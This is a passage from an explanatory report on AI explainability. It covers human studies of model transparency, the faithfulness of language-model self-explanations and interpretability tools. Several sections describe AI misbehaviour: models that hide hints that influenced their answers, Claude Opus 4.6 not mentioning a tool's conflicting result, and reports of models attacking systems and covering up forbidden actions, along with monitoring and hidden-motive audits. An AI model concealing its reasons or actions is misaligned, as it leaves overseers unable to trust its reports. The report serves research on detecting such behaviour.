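The other model used these two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers built the models and chose the apartments so that the two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for all but one apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

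The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. They practised on ten apartments from Manhattan's Upper West Side, learning the real price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten new apartments were ordinary, and the average results for them were as follows.

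| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
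| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula had the most information about their model but were the worst, with a larger average error than people who saw no formula. This fits the definition of overload, although the researchers noticed it only when they went back over the data. Another possible cause they mention is that the longer formula subtracted money for each additional room, which may have looked like a mistake.

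In the 2021 version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare their work with experiments by Lage and colleagues, who asked laypeople to predict the outputs of models made of if-then rules. How well they did depended on the model's size and the number of "cognitive chunks", the units of meaning that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed counting.

Seeing a simple formula did not make people follow the model more closely. Their estimates were about as far from its predictions as those of people with the eight-feature black box (no significant difference, p = .5). On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them, so more trust would have helped.

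The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom but several bathrooms, and the models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. One was a real two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

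Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people who saw a formula to be better at spotting these errors. Instead, those people stayed closer to the model's excessive price for the invented apartment than people with a black box did (p = .003). For the real apartment, they gave less accurate estimates than the black-box groups, though how far their estimates were from the model's predictions did not differ significantly. People with no model gave the most accurate estimates for that apartment.

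A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw a model and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing a formula did not make people significantly worse at correcting the mistakes.

### Pointing out the odd apartments

The researchers had two explanations for the difference. People who estimated a price first had a reason to look at the apartment, so they may have noticed the bathrooms before the formula distracted them. The other explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed it well, so for the odd apartments they had a number in mind that was too high.

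The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed this anchor by leaving out the guessing step. It used only the two-feature model and two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take it into account. A lower estimate in the table means people corrected more of the model's error.

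| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Formula shown, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula shown, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula gave estimates about $110,000 higher for both apartments than people with a black box, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to a statistically insignificant $50,000 or so for the smaller one.

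Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload of a visual kind, which affects what people notice on a display, rather than to a full working memory. The experiment supports this distinction, since the formula contained only three numbers, which is little to remember. In the earlier experiments, too, the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the model's mistakes.

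The evidence for distraction is indirect, because the researchers did not track where people looked. Seeing a sensible formula might instead have made people trust the model too much, and the message could have corrected that too. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But in the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly, and people who saw a formula still corrected the model's error less than people who did not.

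The model's openness clearly helped the researchers. They could see from its formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments it would get wrong. They had time to study the formula and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

### Explaining a music recommender in full

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, explained a music recommender to 17 people aged 19 to 34 with no background in computer science. The recommender searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched the participant's, and picked 20 more artists that those listeners often played. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of the artists' songs the participant would like.

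Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and received paper explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were true) and coverage (how much of the system they described). After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had chosen it.

| Soundness and coverage | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Also included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
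| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | The system's certainty and an overview of the process |
| Both medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | The system's certainty |
| High soundness, low coverage | A sample of the real trees | 5 | |
| Low soundness, high coverage | A tree with only one feature | 15 | The system's certainty and an overview of the process |

Everyone also received a list of the song features the recommender could use. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 10.

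Three of the top four scores came from the group whose explanations had high soundness and high coverage, although the researchers had expected these explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Only people in that group correctly described how the system chose songs in the final questionnaire, and even they didn't understand everything, since the best score was 8.4. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom.

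Coverage seemed to help more than soundness did. People in the two groups with high coverage mentioned more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). The group with high soundness and low coverage had some of the worst scores.

Readers of the sound explanations also showed signs of overload. People who received the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3). They often went back to the sheets for earlier songs, and one said the sheets were hard to look at but that she was searching for things the songs had in common. Kulesza and colleagues also report that these people looked at the overview of the process about half as often as the low-soundness group. However, half of the people with the real trees had never received the overview,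 which could explain the difference.

Oversimplified explanations also had drawbacks. People who saw the one-feature trees reported more mental demand, and this group gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and never energy. The group rightly doubted that the explanations were sound, but wrongly thought they left out important information. Even so, this group gave the most favourable answers when asked about overall benefits and drawbacks.

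### What 17 people can show

Three of the groups had four members and one had five. If the explanations had made no difference, there would have been about a 12% chance that one group would take at least three of the top four places. That is too high to rule out luck, especially because the researchers had expected a different group to win. Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative, and its detailed record of what people said and looked at is more informative than the ranking.

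The scoring also put some groups at a disadvantage. Participants lost marks for saying that the recommender followed a single path through one decision tree, but the medium group's sheets showed only one tree. Someone in that group who understood and believed the sheet would have answered incorrectly. The low scores may therefore have come from the explanation being unsound, not from it being hard to read.

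The study shows that full, sound explanations don't always overload people without technical training. Four such people read sheets about 100 decision trees and 15 similar listeners, and most of them then understood the system better than nearly everyone else in the study. The study can't show how often this would happen with other readers or systems.

### Why both results can be right

Kulesza and colleagues tested whether people understood a system, and every extra sheet described that system. In the apartment experiments, people instead had to judge a price, and they could catch the model's mistakes only by noticing something about the apartment. A formula can improve someone's understanding of the model, as the two-feature formula did, while drawing their attention away from the case they are judging.

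The participants also had different amounts of time and help. In the music study, people spent up to two hours on at most eight songs, and a researcher asked for their reasons after each one. In the first apartment experiment, people worked alone through 22 apartments for a flat payment of $2.50.

The studies also varied different things. Kulesza and colleagues kept the recommender the same and varied how faithfully and fully they explained it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the size of the model and whether people could see inside it, but every formula they showed was true and complete. People used the two-feature formula well, and it described the whole model, so the apartment experiments don't show that leaving things out of an explanation helps.

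A trainee learning how a lender's model works would probably benefit from a full explanation, but a loan officer who already knows the model's rule and is checking a long queue of applications for mistakes might do better with a shorter one.

### Is there a best length?

If both short and long explanations can fail, one of medium length might work best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a language model's reasoning on 15 critical-thinking problems. The explanations varied in length, and some were wrong. People judged correct explanations well at every length, but they judged wrong ones more accurately when they were of medium length than when they were shorter or longer.

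This may be because a short explanation leaves out the step that went wrong and a long one makes it hard to find, but the experiment didn't test the reason. The experiment was also small, with 24 people and 15 problems. That gives 360 judgments, or about 60 for each combination of length and correctness if the researchers divided them evenly. "Medium" only means between the other two lengths tested, so the result doesn't give designers a target word count.

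Longer explanations can also make readers more confident without good reason, which gives them less reason to look for errors. In the experiments in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations increased people's confidence in a language model's answers even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of difficulty outside the laboratory, in more than 84,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health between July and October 2025. They counted the times users repeated or reworded a request, or asked for clarification after a misunderstanding. Most of these conversations were not about how a model worked, but they show how people cope with long answers.

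Longer answers were associated with fewer repeated requests overall, and were not consistently harder to understand. In conversations about money, longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when they contained little information for their length, and with more when they were dense. The two trends crossed at around 150 to 200 words, but Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as a general threshold. Heavier formatting, which designers often use to make text easier to follow, was associated with more repeated requests.

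These patterns don't show what caused the difficulty, since people who ask harder questions may get longer and denser answers. The measure could also miss the worst cases of overload, because people who give up on an answer may not ask for clarification. Wang and colleagues do cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer dialogue and more information increased people's mental load and made them more inclined to stop using a chatbot.

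### Revealing detail gradually

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's internal workings until the user asks for them. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested a similar idea, called progressive disclosure, with 32 people. Their explanations described the data used to train an AI system, not how the system reached a particular output. They tested a summary and a detailed version, each with and without progressive disclosure.

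People found the detailed explanation more demanding but preferred it. It also increased their trust in the system and their sense that the system was fair and that they understood it. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the mental load, although people felt they learned more with it.

Anik and Bunt (2026) add in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper on the same experiment, that the load was only moderate even with detailed explanations, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure therefore had little overload to prevent. It might help more when people face hundreds of features or time pressure.

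The experiment also provides little evidence about what people understood. Anik and Bunt asked participants to list a system's strengths and weaknesses and checked these critiques for accuracy, but they acknowledge that this test is limited, partly because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also saw people skip parts of the detailed explanations. Anik and Bunt warn of the illusion of explanatory depth because someone who reads selectively may feel well informed after missing the part that matters.

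Anik's project page about the experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, says that progressive disclosure kept the load of detailed explanations close to that of summaries, and that people preferred the summaries. Both claims conflict with the published abstract and the workshop paper, which agree with each other and are the more reliable sources.

### Amount or delivery?

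The amount of information matters most when people have to combine all of it. The two apartment formulas appeared in the same format, but people's average error in guessing the model's prediction was twice as large with eight features as with two. Revealing the eight-feature formula one line at a time would not have removed any of the arithmetic. Anik and Bunt similarly found that detail added to the load and that changing how it was delivered did not remove the added load.

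The total amount of information can't explain the other failures, though, because some of the remedies added information. People corrected more of the model's error when they saw the message about odd apartments, even though it gave them more to read. In the music study, people who received sound explanations did better when they also had an overview and more examples of similar listeners. These additions helped people find or make sense of what they needed.

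Information can also go unused because it takes too much work to apply. In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, online workers solved mazes with an AI that sometimes explained its choice of exit. One explanation gave turn-by-turn directions in words, while others drew the route on the maze. The written directions did not reduce people's overreliance on the AI, even though a patient reader could have checked its answer by following them.

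Overload has two sources, which call for different remedies. If a task requires the reader to combine too many facts, someone has to reduce the number by choosing a simpler model or asking a narrower question. If the reader misses something because other details distract from it, presenting the information differently can help without removing any of it. The experiments support this second remedy most strongly when the presentation directs people to the case itself, as the message about the bathrooms did, and less when it only hides details behind a button.

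## When a language model explains itself

Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model reads Ana's application and writes "Denied". Ana can ask why, and it will reply in fluent sentences with as much detail as she wants. She can also ask about any term she doesn't understand. A surrogate tree or a chart of feature weights is much harder to use.

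The reply may not be accurate, because the network generates it the same way it generates any other text. It computes each token from all the text so far, which now includes the application, the denial and Ana's question. Training has made it good at continuing such text, and a sentence about high debt and a past default is a plausible continuation whether or not those features caused the denial. The network can reuse values it computed while reading the application, but it may not. Similarly, a loan officer who read a colleague's rejection letter could write an equally convincing explanation without knowing the colleague's reasons.

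Explanations of any kind of model can be plausible but inaccurate. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, describes the problem as worse for these models because of their size and complexity.

### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

If the model writes "Denied" first and its reasons second, the reasons can't have influenced the decision. Reasoning that the model writes first can influence the decision, because the network takes that text as input when it computes the answer. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought. Developers now train many models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, often in a separate channel from the answer that the user sees.

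Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still have little effect on that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short, corrupted or paraphrased chains of thought and found that models could still reach the right answers. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who measured models' internal activity and found that models often reach an answer early and then keep writing. The text written after that point is like an explanation written after the answer, even though it appears before the stated answer.

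### Testing explanations by prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test self-explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related questions. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one. The observer makes this prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

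normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

We can try this on the original loan model. Ten kinds of applicant differ from Ana in one or two features, and the model approves five of them. An observer who knows only that the model denied Ana might predict ten denials and be right about five. Suppose the observer then reads "You would have been approved with low debt", and predicts approval for everyone with low debt and denial for everyone else. Seven of these predictions are right, so the normalised gain is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40%.

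But the false explanation "Nobody with a past default gets a loan" also leads to seven correct predictions, if the observer assumes that everyone without a past default gets a loan. The test therefore measures how well an explanation predicts nearby cases, and an unsound explanation can predict them well.

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Both questions in a pair described real entries in the dataset, except for the moral dilemmas, which they prepared separately. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and used five language models as observers.

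Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average gain ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

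Explanations account for only some of the remaining prediction errors, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

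Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in roughly 6% to 9% for the larger models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men, despite that principle.

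Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations don't seem to reflect a hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the altered question changed the person's education or occupation. Changing the person's race, sex or age made no difference to the risk. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

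### How much comes from self-knowledge?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it gives sensible reasons for an answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family of the model to predict | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
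| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically significant 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The Gemma models also had an advantage, even though they write no separate reasoning that they could have copied from.

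However, the explanations from other model families, written without access to the first model's internal activity, produced about 90% of the gain. A competent outsider, like the loan officer with the colleague's letter, could therefore use the question and the answer to work out most of what helped the observers.

The experiment also doesn't separate reasoning from later explanation, because the researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. The results were similar when the observers read chains of thought instead. All the observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether these explanations would help people make better predictions. Fluent explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions, as the experiments with visual puzzles showed.

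### Hints that models don't mention

In an older kind of test, researchers plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint. According to Young, the models acknowledged the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint.

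Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with one of six types of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Hint words in the reasoning? | Hint words in the answer? | Share of cases |
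| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the answer showed no sign of the hint, and in 11.8% neither the answer nor the reasoning did. The models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B used hint words in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B used them in its reasoning but not its answer in only 19.6% of cases. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of responses used hint words in both the reasoning and the answer, but when the hint appealed to an earlier answer, such words mostly appeared only in the reasoning.

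Young's percentages depend on a crude measure. The search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up for other reasons, especially in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. A model can also mention a professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The search can also undercount, because it misses paraphrases. The choice of measure changed the results of a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which one automatic method put the models' overall faithfulness at 69.7% and another put it at 82.6%.

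### Why both findings can be right

Young looked only at cases where a model had followed a bad hint, and checked whether it mentioned the hint. Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary questions, where the model's answers were influenced mostly by facts that any explanation would cite, such as a patient's age. A model may describe its use of these facts fairly well and still fail to mention that it used a leaked answer.

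Suppose the lender's language model follows the loan rule, except that it approves anyone whose file contains the note "The manager likes this one". If the model explains its decisions by stating only the rule, an observer could use that explanation to score perfectly on a prediction test made up of files without the note. The observer would fail a test in which the note was added to files that the rule rejects.

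Despite the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, even the best explanations left about two thirds of the observers' mistakes uncorrected, so the explanations could still have omitted a lot. The researchers acknowledge that theirs is an average-case measure, and that they don't know how it relates to situations in which a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons.

Tests with planted hints have a different weakness. They work only on models that follow the hints, and Mayne and colleagues expect this to happen less as models improve. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. To trust its model's explanations, a lender would need both prediction tests for ordinary applications and tests with planted notes for the influences it feared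 most.

### Explaining a model from the inside

Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about it. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and to trace how features affect one another and the output. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out part of a computation.

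Researchers at Anthropic used this approach when they tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool disagreed. To find out why, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had worked out its own answer before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier calculation outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

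This is a good answer to "Why 491 rather than 492?", and one that the model's reply did not contain. But it covers only one step, and doesn't explain how the model calculated 491 or why its reply didn't mention the conflict. Even with these omissions, it is hard to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, describes attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

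Researchers cannot yet fully explain even some tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, that perform simple algorithmic tasks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. ResNet, the image classifier from the start of this report, has more than a million times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network.

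Researchers can always shorten a description by making it vaguer. Gauderis and colleagues note that calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but uninformative. They therefore require each description to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a chosen error. A more accurate description will then often have to be longer.

Explanations based on internal activity can also be plausible but wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. They point out that several popular methods, including some that test causes, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, so researchers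 should check whether their method produces equally convincing explanations of one.

### Are the parts easier to read than researchers thought?

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons, the individual units inside a language model, are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Cammarata, their colleague at the company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers may not need to train a second network to interpret the first.

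In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons they picked by apparent function generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if each part of a model were readable, a person would still have to combine the parts. Suppose a model has a million neurons, each with an accurate one-sentence description. Someone who read one description every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need almost four months to read them all, and would then have to work out which neurons mattered for Ana's denial. Researchers can have AI agents do much of this work, but the agents would then have to explain their findings to people.

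### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while work on translating internal activity into text was progressing.

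Lindsey also gives reasons that concern the models themselves. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and chains of thought may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

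The investigators' question is about a particular action, so it is narrower than "How does this network work?" and a partial explanation can answer it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original, and score them by

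variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting the activations to text and back loses 20% to 40% of their variation.

This score does not reward true or readable English. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a passage. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. At that stage the score was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and later training raised it.

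During that later training, the quality of the writing steadily declined as the reconstructions became more accurate. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, but condensing them to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered it substantially. Some of the clutter that makes the descriptions hard to read therefore carries information about the activation.

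The descriptions also contain many false statements. Researchers can check a description's claims against the text the model was reading, and the descriptions sometimes mention people, books or quotations that aren't there. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

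Statements about the model's own reasoning are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. One way to test them is to intervene on the model's activity. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned the edited description back into an activation and used it to alter the model's activity. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, though imperfectly.

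Another way is to look for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected the training data. They found that it contained foreign-language questions translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Here the descriptions were a good source of hypotheses, even though many of their details were wrong.

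The volume of text is also a problem. Each description is easy to read, but a long conversation produces too many for anyone to read them all. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, and in long ones they analyse selected passages.

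The verbaliser is itself a language model, so the doubt about Ana's explanation applies to it too. It may add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a single fixed calculation at each layer to list words for the concepts the model represents there. A list of words is less likely to contain an invented story, but the reader has to work out how the words fit together.

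Translating a model's activations is one way to inspect them directly, and Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that do this. Such monitors can catch problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The results of an earlier test fit that view. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an AI auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools and 12% to 15% of the time with the translations.

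## How the right explanation depends on who is asking

Anthropic's researchers found cluttered and partly false descriptions of a model's activity useful because they could treat them as leads to check. The same descriptions would be useless to Ana, who can't check them and wants to know how to get a loan. She would be better served by "lower your debt", which wouldn't help anyone trying to work out why a network behaves as it does.

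### The reader in the formulas

In some formal accounts, readers differ only in how much they can take in. Rao's limit k on an explanation's complexity can be higher for a specialist, and the penalty for length in LIME's objective can be lower for someone with more time. For the loan model, a patient auditor would get the full rule, and a hurried applicant might get the brochure rule.

Readers also differ in what they know and which terms they understand. In the framework behind the informativeness theorems, a reader starts with a set of models she considers possible, so the same explanation can answer a question for one reader but not for another. In LIME, the terms readers understand affect what belongs in G, the family of possible explanations. G could include rules about GTP levels for clinicians, but not for the general public, however much time they had.

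Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, put a number on the role of background knowledge. They measure how far an explanation reduces a user's uncertainty about the model's output, given what the user already knows about the case:

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

Here ŷ is the output, e is the explanation and u is the user's knowledge. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits; a fair coin flip has one bit. The best explanation for a user is the one with the highest I, the conditional mutual information. Earlier work used a version without u, so it did not account for what the user knows.

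Suppose a loan officer knows the lender's rule and at most one fact about an applicant, but not the decision. The explanation is then one more fact about the applicant.

| What the officer already knows | Information from the applicant's debt | Information from the default record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the applicant | 0.11 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Income | 0.27 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Job | 0.18 bits | 0.27 bits |
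| Debt | 0 bits | 0.18 bits |

Income and debt together make up one route to approval, and job and default record make up another. An officer who already knows the income therefore learns most from the debt, while one who knows the job learns most from the default record.

Under this measure, an explanation that merely repeats the output gets the highest possible score, since nothing removes more uncertainty about the output. Designers therefore have to restrict what can count as an explanation, for instance to facts about the applicant. Every explanation also scores zero for Ana, because she already knows that the model denied her. She doesn't know what the model would decide if she changed her application, so a measure suited to her would have to replace ŷ with that decision. The calculation also assumes that readers draw every conclusion the explanation supports, which people often fail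 to do.

*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses the same mathematics to adjust the model instead of the explanation. Its method looks for a model whose outputs have low entropy given a signal from the user, so that the user can easily predict them. For a hate-speech detector, the signal could be whether a text contains certain keywords. Someone who judges loan applicants only by their default record has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the loan model's decisions, and none about a model that approves everyone with a clean record. The second model would be easier for that person to predict even if a clean record were a poor guide to who repays. Herman's worry about explanations that cater to the reader's expectations would then apply to the decisions themselves.

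All of these methods need information about the reader. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019), a framework for tailoring explanations to individuals, treats data about the reader as an input alongside the data used to explain the model. It notes that earlier researchers had personalised explanations almost only when the model's own task was personalised. A lender has plenty of data about Ana's finances. These don't show what she knows about lending or what she plans to do next, but the lender could ask her.

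### Ana, an auditor and a developer

If Ana plans to apply again, she needs to know what she can do differently, such as pay down her debt. But if the default on her record belongs to someone else with the same name, she needs to know that it counted against her so that she can have it corrected. A letter that mentioned only her debt would be true but would leave the mistake in place. So the same person can need different explanations, depending on whether she wants to meet the model's criteria or challenge its decision.

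An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats people with a past default can't find out from Ana's letter. "You would have been approved with low debt" gives the decision for two of the 16 kinds of applicant, Ana's own and the same kind but with low debt. The table of all 16 shows that the model approves two of the eight kinds with a default and five of the eight without one.

A developer may be looking for a fault. Suppose a programmer reverses a condition by mistake, so that the job route requires a past default instead of a clean record. The faulty program still approves 7 of the 16 applicants, so the approval rate doesn't reveal the mistake. But it wrongly approves three people, including Ana, and wrongly denies three, including Dev. The only single change that would get Dev a loan is a default on his record. This is absurd as advice to Dev, but it leads the developer to the faulty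 line.

### Evidence that audiences differ

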